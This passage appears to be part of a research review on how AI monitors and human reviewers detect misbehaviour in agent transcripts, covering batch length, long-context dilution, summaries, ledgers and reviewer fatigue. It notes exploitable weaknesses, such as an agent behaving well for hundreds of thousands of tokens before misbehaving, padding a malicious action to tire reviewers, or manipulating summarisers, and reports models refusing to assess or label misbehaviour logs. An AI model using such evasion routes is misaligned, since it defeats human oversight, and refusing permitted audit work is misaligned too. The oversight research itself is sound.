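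It isn't clear why Llama did better with two actions than with one. Han and colleagues suggest that a second action gives the monitor context, which stops it from wrongly flagging mismatches between the request and the plan. Yet adding meaningless filler to the one-action prompt cut false alarms from 41.9% to 22.6%, almost as much as adding a second action did. Llama's peak at two may therefore be partly due to a quirk in how it handles the shorter prompt.

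Longer batches save money. Each call used about 655 tokens of fixed instructions and context plus 135 per action, which comes to 463 tokens per action in batches of two and 217 in batches of eight. For Llama in the retail domain, moving from batches of two to batches of eight saved 246 tokens per action but lowered J by 0.567.

The table also makes long batches look better than they are, because the error was always in the last action. When Han and colleagues moved it to the fourth of eight actions, the hit rate fell from 97.0% to 88.3% for Llama and from 100% to 23.7% for a smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-14B. The monitors had to name the longest opening part of the plan that was safe to run, so a monitor could reject a plan because of a later action and still let the faulty one through.

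### Withheld tool results

Longer batches also gave the monitor fewer action results to read. For example, an agent might look up a customer, an order and several products in seven actions, then exchange an item in the eighth. A monitor that judges only the exchange can read what the first seven actions returned, but one that judges all eight as a plan has no results to read because none of the actions has run yet. The median prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens for one action to 3,264 for eight.

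An eight-action batch in this experiment therefore omits the recent tool results. This does little harm in the billing run, but the retail actions often contain little more than identification numbers, and a monitor needs the earlier results to tell which product or order a number refers to.

To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues attached the results from a correct execution of each plan to the earlier actions in the batch. The faulty and correct versions received identical results, so the results alone couldn't reveal which version was faulty. Llama then judged the retail plans again.

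| Actions read | Hit rate with results | False-alarm rate with results | J with results | J without results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 16.1% | 0.599 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 74.0% | 29.0% | 0.450 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.490 | 0.035 |

At eight actions, adding the results raised d′ from 0.37 to 1.33 and brought c back from −1.70 to −0.11. The hit rate fell by 19 points because the monitor had previously got many of its hits by rejecting nearly everything. Adding the same amount of meaningless filler instead left the false-alarm rate at 96.8%, so the improvement came from the content of the results rather than the number of tokens.

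The retail experiment is therefore mostly evidence about missing observations. Once Llama had the results, the remaining gap in J between two and eight actions came from four extra false alarms among 31 correct plans. That is weak evidence that eight actions are too many to read. In AppWorld, restoring the results raised J at eight actions only from 0.185 to 0.349, well below the 0.501 that Llama reached with one action. About 44% of the AppWorld results were empty, so there was less to restore, and length may explain part of the remaining gap. Han and colleagues restored results only for Llama, so it is unknown how much doing so would help Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

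Llama rejected the plans even though its instructions said that a missing result is never evidence of an error and that every rejection must name a specific fault. When Han and colleagues let it defer instead, it deferred on none of the correct one-action plans and on 19 of the 31 correct eight-action plans, citing a missing observation in 18 of those 19 cases. It reported missing evidence more readily than Xu's monitors, which rarely said that they couldn't verify a session. But on the eight-action plans that Llama still decided, J was only 0.177.

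A monitor that reviews eight actions before any of them runs can't see their results. Han and colleagues tried giving Llama predicted results, but this recovered almost none of the performance lost at eight actions. A monitor that reads finished transcripts does see the results, unless someone has removed them to save space, so the large drop at eight actions shouldn't be used to predict how well offline monitoring works. The figures are pessimistic even for plans. Llama's false-alarm rate was 27.7% on 119 correct eight-step plans that an agent had drafted itself after doing its lookups.

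### Accounts of careful checking

A record can also get longer without gaining any evidence. The billing agent might add a paragraph saying it had checked each step against the instruction to use only the test database. That paragraph might lead a monitor to pass a run it should flag, but it might also give the monitor more claims to check.

Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The monitor read the request, the candidates, extracts from customer reviews and the recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. The assistant's account of its work had four levels of detail:

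- No account.
- A four-step summary.
- A walk through every criterion.
- The same walk-through with an added claim to have rechecked one particular criterion, which was false when the recommendation was wrong.

Five monitors judged each combination three times, with and without labels showing which restaurant each review was about. This produced 4,551 usable judgments. The pooled results without labels were as follows.

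| Account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walk-through | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walk-through and recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The monitors kept catching wrong recommendations, and when they caught one, they correctly named the criterion it had broken 98% of the time. But they rejected correct recommendations more often, which cut their accuracy from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed accounts make monitors more inclined to reject a recommendation, but no worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Length alone doesn't explain the shift, because the longest account caused no more false alarms than the ordinary walk-through.

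The average conceals large differences between monitors.

| Monitor | No labels: no account → fullest account | Labels: no account → fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Without labels, the false-alarm rates of the other two monitors, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, changes small enough to be due to chance. With labels, their rates were flat. The two Claude models share a developer and differ from the other monitors in many ways, so the experiment can't show what made their rates steadier.

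The claim that sensitivity stayed intact is also better supported for some monitors than for others. Gemma's published rates and criteria imply that its d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.2 as the account grew, which fits a pure shift in threshold. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a drop from about 2.2 to 0.7. But Qwen appears to have caught all 57 wrong recommendations in both conditions, so its hit rate had no room to rise with its false alarms. If only its threshold had moved, its true hit rate under the fullest account would have been above 99.99%, and 57 cases are too few to distinguish that from 98%. Determining whether Qwen lost sensitivity or only became more suspicious would require errors hard enough that it sometimes missed them.

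Qwen was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone spot the wrong rejections. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so a team could send Gemma's less confident rejections to a person.

### Labels on the evidence

Without labels naming the restaurant, a monitor might read a complaint about an $80 meal and not know which restaurant served it. Summaries of agent runs can create the same problem. A report that lists "customer invoices copied" and "password used" under the heading "data access" may omit which database each entry concerns.

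Labelling the reviews cut the false-alarm rate under the fullest account by 31 percentage points for Qwen, 28 for Gemma and 21 for MiniMax. Across all monitors and accounts, it multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 0.34. The monitors did not miss noticeably more errors. A stricter threshold would normally have made them miss more, so the labels probably improved sensitivity, as one would expect when information is restored to a record. But the hit rates were again so close to 100% that some change in threshold can't be ruled out as well.

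Chen and colleagues also sorted the monitors' stated reasons for 934 false alarms. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the monitor couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, no monitor gave that reason. But false alarms fell only from 592 to 342, partly because rejections on the ground that no review confirmed some criterion rose from about 60 to about 170. It seems that some monitors would have rejected the recommendation anyway, and gave a different objection once the labels removed the first one. These are the monitors' own explanations, which may not match what caused the verdicts.

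Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm. Among 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them wrong, monitors with no account to read would miss 7 errors and raise 195 false alarms, while monitors with a detailed account would miss none and raise 300. The detailed account is therefore worth including only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 1% of the recommendations were wrong, a miss would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm.

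In every task, monitors could see the review that exposed the error. The experiment shows that a confident account doesn't make monitors ignore evidence in front of them, but it didn't test what happens when the account replaces the evidence. This would happen if a reviewer of the billing run read the agent's description of its work and never saw step 32.

### Very long transcripts

A long coding run can exceed 500,000 tokens, far more than a batch of eight actions. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

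The added text removed no evidence, so the extra misses were the monitors' errors. They did worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. Adding 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it cut the hit rate of a monitor without extended reasoning to 5%. The hit rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

The effect on false alarms is less clear. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they collected only yes-or-no verdicts and did not measure the rate precisely. The diagnosis depends heavily on that rate. If a monitor with a 5% hit rate still flagged 2% of clean transcripts, its d′ would be 0.41, making it close to useless at any threshold. If its false-alarm rate had fallen to 0.01%, its d′ would be 2.07, and a lower threshold could recover many of the missed cases.

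Martin and Roger tried several remedies. Monitors could recognise an obvious attack if the transcript stopped just after it, so checking a run at several points caught more attacks. Each check can also raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, 20 independent checks would flag a third of clean runs. Checks of the same run are likely to make many of the same mistakes, which would lower that figure. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with the firewall transcripts when harmless work came before and after them. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-4.1, on one-line attacks improved its detection of similar attacks but made no significant difference to the firewall cases.

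An agent could exploit this weakness by behaving well for several hundred thousand tokens before it misbehaves. All the attacks in the experiment occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and an attack spread over the whole run might be even harder to catch.

Length can also make monitors more suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (*Paranoid Monitors*, 2026) extended transcripts of an agent that pays a user's debts, and asked seven Claude models from the 3.5 to 4.5 generations to rate how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5. In some runs the agent paid a misspelt address, paid the wrong person or split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated these misbehaving runs clearly higher on average than their benign counterparts when transcripts were short, but the gap almost vanished above 50,000 tokens. Some monitors rated benign runs as more suspicious than misbehaving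 ones.

A vanishing gap between average ratings suggests lost sensitivity, but unlike d′, it doesn't account for the spread of the ratings. Some monitors also failed for a reason unrelated to length. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the split transfers in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money.

The length test in *The Oversight Gap* avoids these difficulties by reporting balanced accuracy. Xu put the decisive answer in the middle of agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When monitors had two runs and an explicit comparison rule, average balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% on the original two-line exchanges to 86.3% at 16 turns. Without the rule, it fell from 65.8% to 55.9%. Knowing what to look for seems to matter more in longer sessions.

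Averages are a poor guide here too. Mistral-24B and Qwen2.5-72B, the two monitors that got worse as sessions grew, were nearly perfect on short sessions. Short-session scores did not predict which monitors would fail on longer ones.

### Short factual records

If monitors overlook evidence in long transcripts, a shorter record might help them find it. Yang and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts from each transcript into a "ledger", and another model rate the run from the ledger alone. For transcripts above 50,000 tokens, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale for most kinds of violation.

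However, the ledger also had the advantage of better instructions, which may explain part of the gain. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so the model writing the ledger was told what to look for. The monitors that read full transcripts were given a general prompt, with an instruction that acting without explicit authorisation was not suspicious.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. One model wrote the ledgers without access to the rules that a second model, the monitor, would later check. Both were copies of Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model. For 300 runs from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly carry out harmful side tasks, the first model reduced transcripts with a median length of 27,800 tokens to ledgers of about 1,100 tokens. Each ledger listed the agent's actions with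 their recipients, amounts and results. On rules that require combining several facts, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.777 with the ledgers and 0.706 with the full transcripts. A model with 31 billion parameters reached 0.713 with the full transcripts.

Most of this gain came from one rule, which forbade emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. To apply it, the monitor has to compare every recipient with every address in the user's messages. The ledgers were significantly better on four of eight sets of rules from three benchmarks, with no detectable difference on the other four.

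The ledger must have helped the small model use evidence already in the transcript. A further test supports this. When the full-transcript monitor had to list the relevant actions before judging, its AUC on the same SHADE-Arena rules was 0.772, compared with 0.780 for the ledgers. A team might therefore get a similar benefit by asking its monitor to take notes on the full transcript.

The ledgers lost evidence in some cases. They worked badly for agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose tool outputs are long, and for rules about what a message said. They also failed when they didn't record who had taken an action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), whose monitors include GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, reports that organising a long run around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it generally raised the monitors' scores. However, some monitors that found better evidence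 understood the agent's decisions less well.

### Lost sensitivity or a moved threshold

The experiments differ in how well they distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in the threshold.

| Change in what the monitor reads | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planned actions instead of two, retail | Fell for all six monitors | Moved towards flagging |
| Eight planned actions instead of two, AppWorld | Fell for the smallest monitor, no clear change for five | Moved towards flagging |
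| Tool results restored to eight retail actions | Rose (Llama) | Moved back towards neutral |
| Fuller account of checking | Steady on average, unclear for Qwen | Moved towards flagging in three of five monitors |
| Labels on the evidence | Probably rose | Unclear |
| 800,000 harmless tokens added | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ledger in place of the transcript | Rose on four of eight sets of rules | AUC does not measure it |

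The first two rows come from a second pass in which Han and colleagues asked for a probability of error instead of a verdict, which let them calculate AUC.

| Monitor | Retail, 2 actions | Retail, 8 actions | AppWorld, 2 actions | AppWorld, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

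In retail, even with the best possible threshold at each length, Llama's J would have fallen from 0.596 with two actions per batch to 0.205 with eight. In AppWorld, a new threshold helped one monitor much more. Han and colleagues chose thresholds on some tasks and tested them on others. This gave Opus 4.8 a J of 0.586 at eight actions, about double the 0.289 from its own verdicts and not detectably below the 0.672 it reached at one action. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 0.360 at eight actions, against 0.652 at one. Most of its loss of AUC in AppWorld came between one action and two, so a comparison that starts at two actions leaves out most of the loss.

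The threshold doesn't always shift in the same direction, either. Monitors rejected more when they had more planned actions or claims to check, but they missed more dangerous actions in transcripts of 800,000 tokens. A team therefore can't correct for length with a fixed adjustment and has to measure hits and false alarms at the lengths its monitor will read. This takes a lot of compute when transcripts are long. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team needs the monitor to read about 300 clean transcripts without flagging any, which is 240 million tokens if each transcript has 800,000.

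## Human reviewers who receive summaries and alerts

A person's verdict on one run often depends on how many harmless runs came before it, whereas a monitor usually evaluates each transcript separately. People adjust their threshold to how often they find something, they get tired, and they read differently once they have seen somebody else's conclusion. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who search medical images or triage security alerts, because few researchers have studied people reading agent transcripts.

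### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

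Those figures leave out false alarms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured both misses and false alarms among radiologists. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancers remained at about 1% of cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

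These rates imply that c was +0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists needed more evidence to report a cancer in the clinic. They also imply a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, but chance could explain that difference because there were only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study.

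A larger body of evidence points to a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (a standardised effect of 1.80), while sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13). The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

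Attempts to reverse the effect fit this explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

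### From images to transcripts

In a typical laboratory search, observers know what the target looks like, can see the whole image and decide within seconds. Someone reviewing the billing run has to read for several minutes, remember the instruction at step 1 and recognise that an ordinary-looking command breaks it. The tasks are similar in that almost every case is harmless.

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of the low-prevalence effect that involves both the observer's criterion and how long the observer searches before giving up. Giving up early probably matters more for transcripts. A reviewer who stops at step 30 never reaches the password at step 31 or the command at step 32, just as if the log had been truncated there. Sensitivity would then fall, even though it holds steady in searches of single images.

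Rarity could also affect transcript review differently because of feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift away from reporting rare targets when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline items as members of the category that has become rare. Reviewers of agent runs often don't get quick, reliable feedback, so rarity might make them overlook misbehaviour or see it in harmless runs, and we can't tell which from the laboratory results.

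When a monitor filters transcripts, misbehaviour makes up a larger share of what human reviewers see. In the earlier example, one transcript in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, compared with one flagged transcript in 63. That is still only 1.6%, close to the prevalence at which observers in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's study missed 30% of targets. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of misbehaviour in a queue of real flags than in a balanced test set.

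### Frequent false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing dangerous events, so most alarms are false. Operators can then lose trust in them and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect triage, using 51 volunteers and simulated security alerts about logins from distant cities. One group saw 50% false alerts and the other saw 86%. Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts, without being told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right. The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer, and a third of the alerts they escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group (both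 medians).

That fall in precision comes mainly from the mix of alerts rather than from worse judgment. The experiment's average scores are enough to calculate each group's false-alarm rate, which is the share of false alerts that its members escalated.

| Share of alerts that were real | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 28% | 1.36 | −0.09 |
| 14% | 69% | 23% | 1.23 | +0.12 |

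The group with few real alerts was slightly less ready to escalate, as in the low-prevalence effect, but the difference in hit rates was not statistically significant. Participants showed no sign of starting to ignore alerts. But the session lasted about an hour, so it can't show what months of false alerts would do.

The same paper reviews earlier work that did find losses. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people caught fewer malicious emails when such emails were very rare. In other experiments, people who knew how often an alarm was right responded to roughly that share of alarms. When they couldn't check the alarms, they tended to respond to all of them or none. A reviewer would be in that position if flags came with no supporting detail, but could check a flag that quotes the command at step 32.

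Evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. It also cites simulator studies in which false alarms reduced drivers' compliance and others in which they made little difference.

Reviewers may also relax when most of what they see is acceptable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approvals of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure the code's quality, and if the agents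 improved, more approvals and fewer comments could be the right response.

### Fatigue and disagreement at approval gates

An approval gate pauses an agent before a risky action until a person allows it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used measurements of an AI guard and a simulation of its human reviewer to study which actions a gate should escalate.

Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and deliberately included many hard cases. The guard used fixed rules to score the risk of clear cases and a language model to score the rest. It could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all of the safe ones.

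Turan then had three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded) label the same actions. Their agreement was κ = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which suggests that they disagreed mainly because they had different thresholds for calling an action safe. No people took part, so κ doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree.

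Reviewers disagree about what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Three people noticed that ticket prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. When reviewers apply different standards, one may count an alert as correct while another counts it as a false alarm, so a monitor's measured error rates depend on whose labels the developer uses.

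Turan's result about fatigue comes entirely from the simulation. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfect up to a capacity of C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reaching 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
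|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises at first as the guard escalates more actions, because escalation lets the reviewer stop actions that the guard would have allowed. But each escalation also tires the reviewer for every later one, and eventually this fatigue reduces safety more than the extra checks improve it. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

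Turan states that the rise and fall follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed approval or were forbidden, so the best escalation rates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare.

### Summaries and verdicts that come first

A reviewer who sees a machine's conclusion first may anchor on it and judge the evidence by whether it fits. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested computer prompts that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Wrong prompts caused more false alarms than no prompts, and people raised more when prompts appeared automatically than when they had to ask for them.

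*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments on checking AI-generated statements, which varied whether people saw search results, selected evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Verdicts and confidence scores led people to rely too much on the AI, while search results and evidence alone did not.

Two further studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest to testing reviewers who read summaries of agent runs. Participants judged whether a browsing agent's answer was correct. In one study, 12 people saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with linked evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

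| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Those who saw the flowchart, which emphasised that process, did worst. But each kind of summary was used with different tasks, and there were only about 23 judgments of wrong answers for each kind, so the ranking is tentative.

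The other study gave 12 new people either the ordinary trace or the trace with a checklist linked to the evidence. Average accuracy was 73% with the trace alone and 77% with the checklist. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version. The gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 seconds without it.

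The checklist also made people about as confident in their wrong approvals as in their right ones. With the trace alone, their average confidence was 5.0 out of 7 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one. With the checklist, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A team that rechecks only its least confident approvals could therefore no longer rely on confidence to find the wrong ones. One possible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked that requirement as met.

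### Reviewing agents in scientific work

Scientists often need to know how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result is right. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its routine work. One agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures were within the accepted range, so the team at first thought it had succeeded. A review of the procedure showed that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

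That kind of review can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite another system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

For a task about how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher used a shorter check, a plot of the left and right front legs. The plot should show the legs moving alternately, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This heavily reduced record exposes one kind of error quickly but can miss others. For instance, if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the plot can still look plausible. These observations come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often either kind of error occurs.

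### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people find misbehaviour in the same agent runs from summaries alone and from full transcripts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues always left the full trace available. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of agent runs. Eight people answered questions more accurately (93% against 80%) and 38% faster with the new display, but the questions were about facts such as how long a step took. *Atlas* (2026) studied how 14 people made sense of long research runs. Neither task was to detect misbehaviour.

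A direct test would need pairs of runs like the billing breach and its permitted twin, with summaries by a writer who doesn't know which is which. Each reviewer would see a given run in only one form: the summary, the transcript, or the summary followed by the transcript. Comparing results from the summary alone and the transcript alone would measure how much detection suffers when people don't read in full. Comparing results from the transcript with and without a summary first would measure how much the summary anchors their judgement. Reviewers should rate their suspicion on a scale, so that researchers can separate how well they tell breaches from permitted runs from how readily they flag a run. The experiment should also record reading time, since people reading summaries might miss more breaches per run but catch more per hour.

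Researchers would need about 150 judgments of misbehaving runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 75% to 60%. They would need more if each reviewer judged several runs. If half the runs contained misbehaviour, that would mean 300 readings per condition, or 50 hours for full transcripts at ten minutes each. If 1% did, it would mean 15,000 readings per condition, or 2,500 hours. Researchers could avoid most of this extra reading by planting cases in reviewers' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did, but it might take months to collect enough judgments.

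## Summaries in routine monitoring and incident investigation

AI developers use summaries to oversee more activity than people could read. The best-documented method is hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). Anthropic developed it after giving its Claude models the ability to operate a computer. The company mainly worried that customers would misuse this ability, so reviewers looked for harmful users rather than a misbehaving agent.

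### Summarising the summaries

The method has four steps.

1. A model summarises each interaction, which consists of an input and Claude's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary has a few hundred, and covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that user employs Claude. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
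3. The model also assigns the activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The tier determines which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a breach of Anthropic's rules, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic uses a summariser alongside classifiers, which score each interaction separately for harms that their developers anticipated. Anthropic also gives the summariser a list of harms, but instructs it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

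Summaries of many interactions can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same in both cases, so scoring it alone can't separate them. The difference may be obvious in 300 summaries from one user, because a tester would probably click many buttons on one site, while a click farm would click adverts on many sites. As with pooling weak records, it helps to combine interactions that share a source.

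The pattern survives only if the interaction summaries keep the name of the site. Some summarisers are designed to discard such details. In Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, a model summarises each of an agent's actions in about ten words on what it did and ten on its likely motive. The model is instructed to leave out the content of successful outputs and to describe the same action in different projects in nearly the same words. This suits Hodoscope's comparisons between groups of runs but would work badly for the billing run, because copying from the test database and copying from the live one could both become "Copied invoice records, for reproducing an export fault". The motive in the summary is also a guess, and the obvious guess at step 32 is an innocent motive.

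Random omissions are more likely to hide a single harmful request than repeated harm. Even if the summary of that request is good, the report on the user may not cite the request, and a random sample of 20 of the user's 300 interactions has less than a 7% chance of including it.

### What the quality figures leave open

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked the interaction summaries against the originals, using both real customer activity and the company's own attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (containing nothing invented) and completeness (covering everything important). They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm, counting "Mostly" as enough, and 98% complete enough.

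These figures are averages over a varied sample, so they can hide failures on the cases that matter. If 1% of interactions are harmful, a summariser that writes incomplete summaries of all the harmful ones and complete summaries of the rest still scores 99% for completeness. More generally, if a share q of the rated interactions is harmful and a share C of all the summaries is complete, completeness among the harmful interactions could be as low as 1 − (1 − C)/q, or 0 if that is negative. The same formula applies to accuracy.

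| Share of rated interactions that are harmful | Lowest possible completeness among harmful ones | Lowest possible accuracy among harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 96% | 92% |

The sample included deliberate attacks, so harmful interactions probably made up a much larger share of it than of ordinary traffic. If that share was as high as 50%, the figures are reassuring. But Sumers and colleagues don't report it, so the figures could be consistent with any row of the table.

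Summaries may fail more often on harmful interactions, because people who misuse a model may disguise what they are doing or try to manipulate the summariser. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt secret to make manipulation harder. Some models also refuse to examine records of misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to label agents' logs. Human raters could also miss these failures, since a rater who overlooked a password in a long original would mark a summary that omitted it as complete.

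The reports on whole users are harder to check. Anthropic's reviewers opened the original interactions only if they agreed that the report suggested a breach. The team then compared the model's harm tiers with the reviewers' verdicts and adjusted the prompt to improve the tiers. This can measure how many flagged users were harmful, but it reveals little about users whose reports made them look harmless. Suppose 20 users are harmful, and the reports reveal 12 of them. If reviewers confirm all 12, and the model had assigned 11 to a harmful tier, its measured hit rate is 92% (11 of 12). Its true hit rate is 55% (11 of 20), but the measurement leaves out the other eight harmful users because reviewers never opened their interactions.

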